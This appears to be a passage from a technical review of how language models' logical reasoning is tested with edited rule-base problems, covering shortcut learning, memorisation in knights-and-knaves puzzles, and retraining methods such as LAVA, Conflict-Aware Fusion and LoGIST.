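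The question given to students in the human study mentioned all three possibilities, while GPT-3's prompt ended with "Yes or no?", even though the right answer to an Unknown problem was "maybe". Sanyal and colleagues chose the prompt that worked best, and increasing the number of solved examples from three to ten made almost no difference. Still, the question's wording may have caused some of GPT-3's mistakes, and testing GPT-3 with the students' wording would have been an easy way to check.

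### Problems from a different generator

A model can also fail on unedited problems. Zhang and colleagues showed this with simple rule bases that have up to 30 attributes, up to 120 rules and no negation. In these rule bases, a statement is True if the rules prove it and False otherwise.

They sampled these problems in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random and then computes the labels. The labels-first method gives each attribute a label and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem in the format, though with different probabilities. They trained a separate BERT model on problems from each method and tested both models on problems from both methods. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers by proof depth.

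| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Proof length doesn't easily explain the last row, because the model does worse at depth 2 than at depth 6. Training on both kinds of problem didn't solve the difficulty. The resulting model did well on both kinds, but got only 55.2% right at depth 6 when the researchers changed the labels-first method to allow more alternative proofs.

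Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical features of the problems. For example, a rule base with more rules offers more ways to prove a statement. In the rules-first data, about half of the problems with 38 rules are labeled True, compared with 93% of those with 80 rules. A model can use the number of rules to improve its guesses, but the relationship between that number and the label differs between sampling methods.

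To test this explanation, they balanced the labels for each number of rules up to 80 and trained a new model. Its accuracy on labels-first problems of depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, so the number of rules caused part of the loss, but most of the loss remained. Balancing several features at once quickly becomes impractical. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 91% are True. Among those that also share the same number of rules and average rule length, the figure can reach 99%, and balancing such a group would require sampling at least 56 times as many problems.

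This matters for ROBUSTLR because its generator is a modified version of the labels-first method. A useful control would be to test its fine-tuned models on unedited problems from a rules-first generator. If they failed on those too, their low scores on the edited problems might have little to do with the edits.

Sanyal and colleagues filtered their training data and plotted the labels against seven counts, including the numbers of facts, rules and negated rules. They found no significant bias. This makes a shortcut based on a single count unlikely, though a combination of counts could still predict the label. They also rely on their experiment, mentioned earlier, that left out Unknown problems.

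### Training and testing without Unknown

The next table gives the scores that Sanyal and colleagues report for RoBERTa-Large when they trained and tested it with and without Unknown problems.

| | "And" | "Or" | "Not" | Contrast average | Equivalence average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Unknown | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Without Unknown | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The model still scored about 15 points lower than it did on in-distribution data. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the model fails to learn the operators robustly even when the training data contains no misleading statistics.

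The experiment suggests that simple counts aren't the only cause of failure, because each rule base had equal numbers of True and False statements. But the word-matching shortcut described earlier was still possible, and removing the Unknown problems created a perfect shortcut in the contrast sets. The next table lists all the problems that remain when the original answer is True. The letters mean the same as before, and the statement to judge is q.

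| Family | Rule | Facts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | if p then q | p | True |
| "And" | if p and t then q | p, t | True |
| "And" | if p and t then not q | p, t | False |
| "Or" | if p or t then q | p | True |
| "Or" | if p or t then q | p, t | True |
| "Or" | if p or t then not q | p | False |
| "Or" | if p or t then not q | p, t | False |
| "Not" | if p then not q | p | False |

If the rule concludes q, the answer is True, and if it concludes "not q", the answer is False. The same holds when the original answer is False. The conclusion matcher described earlier would therefore score 1.00 on all three sets without using the conditions. Changing every "and" to "or" would not change any labels.

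The rise from 0.47 to 0.83 is therefore not evidence that RoBERTa-Large learned the operators. Its remaining mistakes aren't good evidence that it struggles with "and" or "or" either, since it could have answered every problem without understanding those words. If it made mistakes only on problems where the edit reversed the rule's conclusion, it solved about 85% of those problems in the "not" set and 64% in the "and" set.

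These mistakes may happen because the model compares the statement with every rule and matches the wrong one. The edit adds "not" to one rule's conclusion, but another rule's condition may still contain the same words without "not". Separating the mistakes by whether the statement's words appear in a second rule would test this.

A test with only two labels can still depend on the operators if each rule base has one rule for each answer and only one of the two rules applies.

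| Rules | Fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| if p or t then q; if p and t then not q | p | True |
| if p and t then q; if p or t then not q | p | False |
| if p then q; if not p then not q | p | True |
| if not p then q; if p then not q | p | False |

The conclusion matcher can't solve these problems because it finds both q and "not q". The order of the rules should vary, and some problems should have an "and" rule that applies and an "or" rule that doesn't. Otherwise a model could simply follow the rule that contains "or".

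### Memorised training problems

A model can show a similar pattern of failure if it recalls the answer to a familiar problem and misses a change to it. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The only solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knight, both must be knights.

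This edit changes one claim within a person's statement, while another kind replaces the whole statement. A solver checks that each edited puzzle has exactly one solution and that this solution differs from the original one, so a model that outputs the memorized original answer will always be wrong.

The memorisation score combines two quantities. Accuracy is the share of original puzzles that the model solves, and the consistency ratio is the share of those that it still solves after the edit:

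memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio).

The memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. For example, a model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 30 of those after editing has a consistency ratio of 1/3 and a memorisation score of 0.60. A low score is good only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores 0.

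Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on puzzles involving two to eight people, with a separate run for each number of people and mostly 1,000 puzzles per run. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 50%. Renaming the people or reordering their statements hurt performance less than changing a claim. They take this as a sign that the models can handle new phrasing, but neither renaming nor reordering affects the solution, so a partly recalled answer could still be right.

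The largest effect came from swapping the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 80%. Memorisation probably explains only part of this effect, because the new definitions also contradict the usual associations of the word "knight".

A drop after an edit doesn't prove memorisation, since the model may find that kind of puzzle difficult. Comparing training puzzles with held-out ones helps to separate memorisation from difficulty. Among the five- and eight-person puzzles they solved, the models were generally more consistent on held-out puzzles than on training puzzles, as one would expect if they recalled the answers to some training puzzles that they could not work out. Among the three-person puzzles they solved, consistency was similar for both sets. A further check would be to count how often the wrong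 answer to an edited puzzle is the right answer to the original.

The models also learned something general while they memorised. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. During training, its memorisation score rose even though the share of solved puzzles that it failed after an edit tended to fall. The score can still rise because the model also solves more of the original puzzles. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) report the same combination on a second kind of logic puzzle in the version they published under the same title.

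An answer can involve both recall and reasoning. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that when language models memorise wrong labels, they build on their existing reasoning mechanisms rather than replacing them with a separate look-up.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the ROBUSTLR results, because the fine-tuned models also solved almost all the held-out problems. It is a more plausible explanation in Bao and Fu's benchmark, where most of the edited problems were versions of training problems. Scoring the edited versions of the 80 training problems separately from those of the 20 held-out problems would show whether memorisation affected the results.

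### Choosing the next test

A failure can have several causes at once, so each row of the next table gives a likely cause and a test that could rule it out.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The model also does badly on unedited held-out problems | It has not learned the original task | Improve its training before testing any edits |
| The total falls, but accuracy on each label does not | The mix of labels changed | Recalculate the total with the training mix |
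| True and False problems stay easy, but Unknown ones fail | The model applies rules without checking every condition | Use rule bases with two opposing rules, only one of which applies |
| A logical rewrite and an equally unfamiliar paraphrase cause similar losses | The wording is unfamiliar | Train on paraphrases without the logical rewrite, then test the rewrite again |
| Scores recover when the distractors are gone | The model has trouble finding the relevant sentences | Add unrelated sentences of the same length a few at a time |
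| Scores level off as the training set grows | The training data lacks the cases that distinguish the operators | Replace some training problems with those cases, keeping the total the same |
| Scores keep rising with model size after equal training | The smaller models lack capacity or find worse solutions | Set a small model's weights by hand to see whether it can solve the task |
| Unedited problems from another generator also fail | The model uses statistical features of its training data | Balance the strongest feature, retrain and repeat the test |
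| Edited training problems fail more often than edited held-out ones | The model recalls the original answers | Count how often its wrong answer matches the original one |
| Several people independently give the same answer, and it differs from the label | The label is wrong or the English is ambiguous | Rerun the solver and compare the English with the formula |

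## Train on edited problems and test whether the repair transfers

Training a model on some of the edited problems it fails usually raises its score on new problems with the same kind of edit, but the model may have learned only how to handle that edit. In the negation experiment described earlier, one set of training pairs taught DeBERTa to handle a single "not" perfectly, but the model nearly always failed when two of them cancelled out.

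A repair transfers if the model also improves on a kind of edit that was left out of its training data. Most of the methods below were not tested this way or did badly when they were. The main exception, LoGIST, gives the model a diagram from which a simple program could read the answer.

### Retraining on LAVA's examples

Gaskell and colleagues trained each target model further on the original problems and LAVA's edited ones. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this training.

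| | Edited, before | Edited, after | Original, before | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 71.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 47.5 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 89.1 |

The edited set seems to include failed attacks too, although the paper describes this as training on the successful ones. RoBERTa-Large's score of 71.4% equals 100% minus LAVA's success rate of 28.6%, and the same relationship holds for the other two models.

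After retraining, RoBERTa-Large's error rate on the edited problems fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. However, the attacker had chosen those edits to mislead the original model, and the paper reports no new attack on the retrained one. An attacker trained against the retrained model might find other edits that mislead it, so the 3.1% doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed. It is also unclear whether the retraining used edited versions of the test problems. If it did, some of the improvement could be memorisation.

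DistilRoBERTa gained 13.4 points on the original problems, so the extra training helped with more than the edited ones. But the model had also been trained on many more problems. Training a second copy on the same number of new, unedited problems would show how much of the gain came from the edits.

Gaskell and colleagues built versions of the LAVA attacker that each lack one kind of edit, which would make a transfer test easy. They could retrain a model on problems from the version without deletion, then attack it with deletions. Rules about "someone", which LAVA's edits can't create, would be another good test.

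### Augmentation with logical rewrites

Other researchers create extra training examples by changing the logic of existing text, a method they call logic-driven data augmentation. They mostly work with exam questions in which a model reads a short passage and picks one of four answers.

*Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds of change. Its system, LReasoner, adds statements that follow from the passage by laws of equivalence. It also trains on passages in which a few changed words alter the logical meaning. AMR-LDA, the method in *Abstract Meaning Representation-Based Logic-Driven Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2023), converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, changes the graph according to a law of logic, and converts the result back into English. *LFC-DA*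 (2025) starts from formulas instead, searches for new ones that its rules allow, and has a language model write them as text.

*LFC-DA* reports higher accuracy on two collections of exam questions, ReClor and LogiQA. This shows that the extra data is useful, but not that a model can handle an unfamiliar edit. Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models with Task Structure*. They shuffled the four options, or replaced the correct one with "none of the other options is correct". The next table gives accuracy on ReClor, where random guessing would score 0.25.

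| | Original | Options shuffled | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMR-LDA, trained on ReClor | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.336 |
| AMR-LDA, trained on three exam collections | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.290 |
| GPT-4, without fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.841 | 0.145 |

AMR-LDA's perfect invariance to shuffling comes from its design. The model scores each option separately, so it never receives them in any order.

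Accuracy fell to near chance when the correct option was replaced. Adding two more exam collections to the training data raised accuracy on the original questions by 16 points but lowered accuracy on the questions with replaced answers by five points. The improvement was therefore specific to the usual form of the question.

But this is weak evidence about logic. A model that reads one option at a time can't check the others before scoring "none of the other options is correct". It can get the question right only if the three wrong options all happen to score lower. A reasoner could rank the ordinary options correctly and still fail.

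Bao and colleagues also added questions with shuffled and replaced options to the training data, which markedly improved results on both the original and the changed questions. For models that generate text, a high proportion of changed questions helped on most tasks when there were more than 10,000 training examples, but not when the training set was small. Here too, the models had trained on the same kinds of change they were tested on.

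### Four stages of training on one template

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* describes a longer repair, aimed at the failures on deletions, contradictions and rewrites described earlier. It trains one model in four stages:

1. The model learns from worked solutions to 11,200 problems, including edited and contradictory ones. Every solution begins by checking the facts.
2. For contradictory rule bases, the training data pairs a solution that stops at the contradiction with one that carries on. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the first more probable relative to the second.
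3. A penalty pushes the model to give the same output for a problem and an equivalent rewrite.
4. The model writes its own solutions, and a solver rewards those that end with the right answer.

The third stage responds to a weakness that remained after the first two, when accuracy could still fall from 1.000 to 0.327 on rewrites with De Morgan's laws. Let x be a problem, x′ its rewrite and y a correct solution of T tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position t, the model has a probability for every possible next token. Call these probabilities Pₜ when the model reads x and Qₜ when it reads x′, with the same earlier part of y in both cases. The penalty is

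L = (1 / 2T) × Σₜ [KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) + KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ)].

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w)), summed over the possible tokens w.

Swapping P and Q usually changes the divergence, so the penalty averages both directions. Suppose the only possible tokens are "True" and "False", and the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the rewrite. The two divergences are 0.23 and 0.31, and the penalty is 0.27. The penalty would be 0 if both probabilities were 0.9 or if both were 0.1. Only the ordinary training loss, which the method adds to the penalty, favours the correct solution.

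In the fourth stage, a program extracts the final answer from the model's solution and compares it with the answer from a forward chainer. The reward is +1 if the answers match and −1 if they don't or if the program can't find an answer in the solution. Training uses REINFORCE, as LAVA does for its attacker, but with this reward instead of the log probability of a wrong label.

### What each stage gains and loses

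The next table gives accuracy for two models. The first row for Qwen3-8B is after stage 1 only.

| | Base problems | Essential rule deleted | Contradiction added | Stacked rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, stages 1 and 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, after stage 3 | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, after stage 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-8B, stage 1 | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.656 | 0.006 |
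| Qwen3-8B, after stage 3 | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, after stage 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The invariance penalty noted earlier caused the smaller model's losses after stage 3. According to the paper, the penalty suppresses every change in the output, including changes that the logic requires. But it compares a problem only with its equivalent rewrites and never directly penalizes a new answer after a deletion, so the model must have extended the invariance to edits where it doesn't apply.

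Another possibility is that the model forgot what it had learned about the other edits, because stage 3 trains on base problems and their rewrites. The fall from 1.000 to 0.812 on the base problems fits this explanation better, since excessive invariance should not make a model fail on unedited problems. Repeating stage 3 on the same data without the penalty would separate the two effects.

The solver reward encourages the model to keep its answer after a rewrite, which leaves the right answer the same, and to change it when a deletion changes the right answer. It restores the smaller model's scores on deletions and contradictions but lowers its score on rewrites by 22 points. The first two stages had already produced perfect scores on everything else, so the only gain from the last two together is on rewrites, from 0.635 to 0.773. The table has no row for stage 4 without stage 3, so the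 penalty may not have been necessary.

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* attributes the remaining errors to the smaller model's limited capacity, because they occur mostly when a problem combines three or more laws. The score of 0.993 after stage 3 doesn't refute this, since a model that makes little use of the rules can still do well on edits that never change the answer. But in stage 4, half of each training batch was base problems, and rewrites shared the other half with deletions and contradictions, so adding more rewrites might help as much as using a larger model.

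The paper reports conflicting results in a comparison meant to show whether the initial check of the facts matters. In two tables, a Qwen2 model trained on a mixture of edited problems, without the check, scores 0.525 on base problems and 0.405 after essential deletions. But its score on contradictions is 0.972 in one table and 0.000 in the other. Even the higher score could result from the model usually answering False, which is the required answer to every question in that test. In the sample of base problems that the paper checks with Lean, 32 of 61 questions are labeled False, so always answering False would score 0.525.

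### The same template and the same edits

The perfect scores after stage 4 are harder to dismiss, because a model could not get them by always giving the same answer. But the training data included every kind of edit in the test, and all the problems come from the one template described earlier. Although the names and some of the rules vary, a model could still learn features specific to that template.

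For instance, the printed contradiction is the only fact that contains "not". If the other problems resemble it, a model could answer False whenever a fact contains "not", and otherwise check that the usual rules are present, without ever comparing the premises with one another. The solver reward depends only on the final answer, so this shortcut would earn the full reward, even though the paper claims that the reward leaves the model nothing to exploit. A second template in which some facts contain "not" without contradicting anything would expose the shortcut.

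The paper also tests a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on datasets it was not trained on, including LogicNLI, which consists of facts, rules and statements, and MNLI, which consists of ordinary sentence pairs.

| | LogicNLI (%) | MNLI, contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.5 | 34.1 |
| Mixture of edited problems | 65.2 | 41.5 |
| Stage 1 | 92.4 | 78.3 |
| All four stages | 98.2 | 89.4 |

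The MNLI test uses only pairs that contradict each other, and the caption suggests that the LogicNLI test does too. If so, a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100% on both. All four versions also had to begin with a step called "Detect Contradiction", and the training had rewarded finding one. Accuracy on pairs without a contradiction would show whether the model had learned to detect contradictions or just to report them whether or not they exist.

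### A diagram that equivalent formulas share

In LoGIST ("logical structure-guided reasoning"), Liu and colleagues give the model a second input that is identical for all rewrites, instead of showing it many of them.

This input is a decision diagram, which represents a formula as a series of yes-or-no questions. Each route ends at 1 if its answers make the formula true and at 0 if they make it false. LoGIST joins all the facts and rules with "and", so 1 means every premise holds. A program arranges the questions in a fixed order, starting with the statement to judge. It then merges identical parts and removes any question whose answer makes no difference. Equivalent formulas about the same statements produce the same diagram if the questions are in the same order.

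Suppose the rule base contains the fact "Anna is tall" and the rule "If Anna is tall, then she is kind", and the statement is "Anna is kind". The premises are all true only if Anna is both tall and kind.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is Anna kind? | 0 | Go to 2 |
| 2. Is Anna tall? | 0 | 1 |

This diagram stays the same if we replace the rule with its contrapositive or with "Anna is not tall, or she is kind", but it changes if we replace the rule with "If Anna is tall and quiet then she is kind".

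| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is Anna kind? | Go to 3 | Go to 2 |
| 2. Is Anna tall? | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Is Anna tall? | 0 | Go to 4 |
| 4. Is Anna quiet? | 1 | 0 |

The premises can now all hold even if Anna is not kind, provided that she is tall and not quiet.

A small network, the encoder, turns each diagram into a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues train it to give similar numbers to diagrams with the same shape and different numbers to those with different shapes, whatever the questions are about. They then freeze the encoder and add layers to the language model that let it use these numbers while writing its answer.

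### LoGIST's results

The encoder and the language models were trained only on problems with ordinary if-then rules, so all the rewrites in the test were new to them. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B after reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with LoGIST (%) | Flip rate (%) | Flip rate with LoGIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.2 | 73.0 | – | – |
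| Material implication | 60.8 | 65.4 | 38.1 | 19.9 |
| Double negation | 61.2 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 20.1 |
| De Morgan | 60.0 | 64.7 | 34.7 | 22.4 |
| Mixed | 62.7 | 66.8 | 37.1 | 16.6 |

LoGIST cuts the flip rate on mixed rewrites by more than half, but accuracy rises by only 4.1 points. Rewriting still lowers accuracy almost as much as before, by 6.2 points instead of 7.5. These figures imply that the model solves between 48% and 63% of problems in both forms without LoGIST, and between 62% and 67% with it. The ranges are wide because some flips go from one wrong answer to another. With LoGIST, the model gives the same wrong answer in both forms on at least 16.6% of problems.

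Part of the fall in flips may also come from steadier output, since models trained by reinforcement learning may vary more from run to run. Liu and colleagues don't report how often these models change their answers to an unchanged problem, with or without LoGIST. The benefit is much smaller for the version trained on worked solutions, whose flip rate on mixed rewrites falls from 19.0% to 15.8%.

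### How much the diagram has already solved

Building the diagram takes as much logical work as solving the problem. If the premises are consistent and the first question is about the statement to judge, a program can find the label from the diagram's first row alone. In the first example, answering "no" leads straight to 0, so the premises can't all hold unless Anna is kind, and the label is True. If "yes" led straight to 0, the label would be False. In the second example, neither answer leads straight to 0, so the label is Unknown.

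The language model doesn't make full use of this, or its accuracy would be close to 100%. When Liu and colleagues wrote the diagram out as text in the prompt, accuracy on the original problems fell from 68.3% to 67.4%, and the flip rate on mixed rewrites rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. They conclude that LoGIST's gains come from how it encodes the structure, not just from access to it. A further control supports them, since Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.0% on mixed rewrites without LoGIST, 59.5% with an untrained encoder, and 62.0% with the trained one.

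But the trained encoder may be useful because it makes the answer easier to find. Diagrams in which "no" leads straight to 0 have a different shape from those in which "yes" does, so training the encoder to separate shapes also separates most True problems from False ones. A simple classifier trained to predict the label from the encoder's numbers alone could test this. Moving the statement to the end of the question order would also help test it, because the statement's label would no longer be visible in the first row.

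The rewrites are also less unfamiliar than they appear, because only the text takes a new form. Each rewritten problem has the same diagram as the original, so the encoder receives no new logical form. Liu and colleagues did not test edits that change the answer, which would also change the diagram. They also did not remove the diagram after training to see whether the language model had learned anything it could use without one.

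### Without the correct formulas

The main results use diagrams built from the formulas that generated the problems. Ordinary text comes without formulas, so Liu and colleagues also had the original Llama-3.1-8B translate the English into formulas. On mixed rewrites, only 15.3% of its translations matched the correct formulas exactly, mostly because it used different names for the same properties, but 73.6% had the right structure.

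| | Original | Material implication | Double negation | De Morgan | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 70.2 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Diagram from translations | 72.2 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| Diagram from correct formulas | 73.0 | 65.4 | 66.1 | 64.7 | 66.8 |

LoGIST keeps most of its gain, so it doesn't depend on perfect formulas. But an ordinary solver could use the same translations. If a translation with the right structure is enough to derive the right label, the solver would get at least 73.6% of the mixed rewrites right, eight points more than LoGIST. Any method that supplies a diagram needs to be compared with a solver in this way, because the language model may be introducing errors when the diagram already determines the answer.

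### Leave out one kind of edit at a time

A better way to test transfer would be to train several copies of a model, each on all kinds of edit but one, and test each copy on the missing kind. With ROBUSTLR, for example, researchers could train one copy on edits that add "and" or "or" and test it on edits that add "not". They could train another on merged rules and test it on contrapositives. The held-out edits should include some that change the answer and some that preserve it. Researchers should also train one more copy on the same number of unedited problems, to measure the benefit of more data alone.

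The next table shows how far the existing experiments are from this design.

| Method | Edits in training | Kinds of edit held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA retraining, RoBERTa-Large (Gaskell and colleagues) | Negated statements, deletions, facts replaced with rules | None | 71.4% to 96.9% on LAVA's edits, with no fresh attack |
| AMR-LDA on ReClor (Bao and colleagues) | Equivalence rewrites | Shuffled options, replaced answers | 81.2% on shuffled options, 33.6% on replaced answers |
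| Four stages, Qwen2-1.5B (*Conflict-Aware Fusion*) | Deletions, contradictions, rewrites | None | 100% on deletions and contradictions, 77.3% on stacked rewrites |
| LoGIST, Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO (Liu and colleagues) | None | Material implication, double negation, De Morgan, mixed | On mixed rewrites, accuracy from 62.7% to 66.8% and flip rate from 37.1% to 16.6%, with the diagram supplied |
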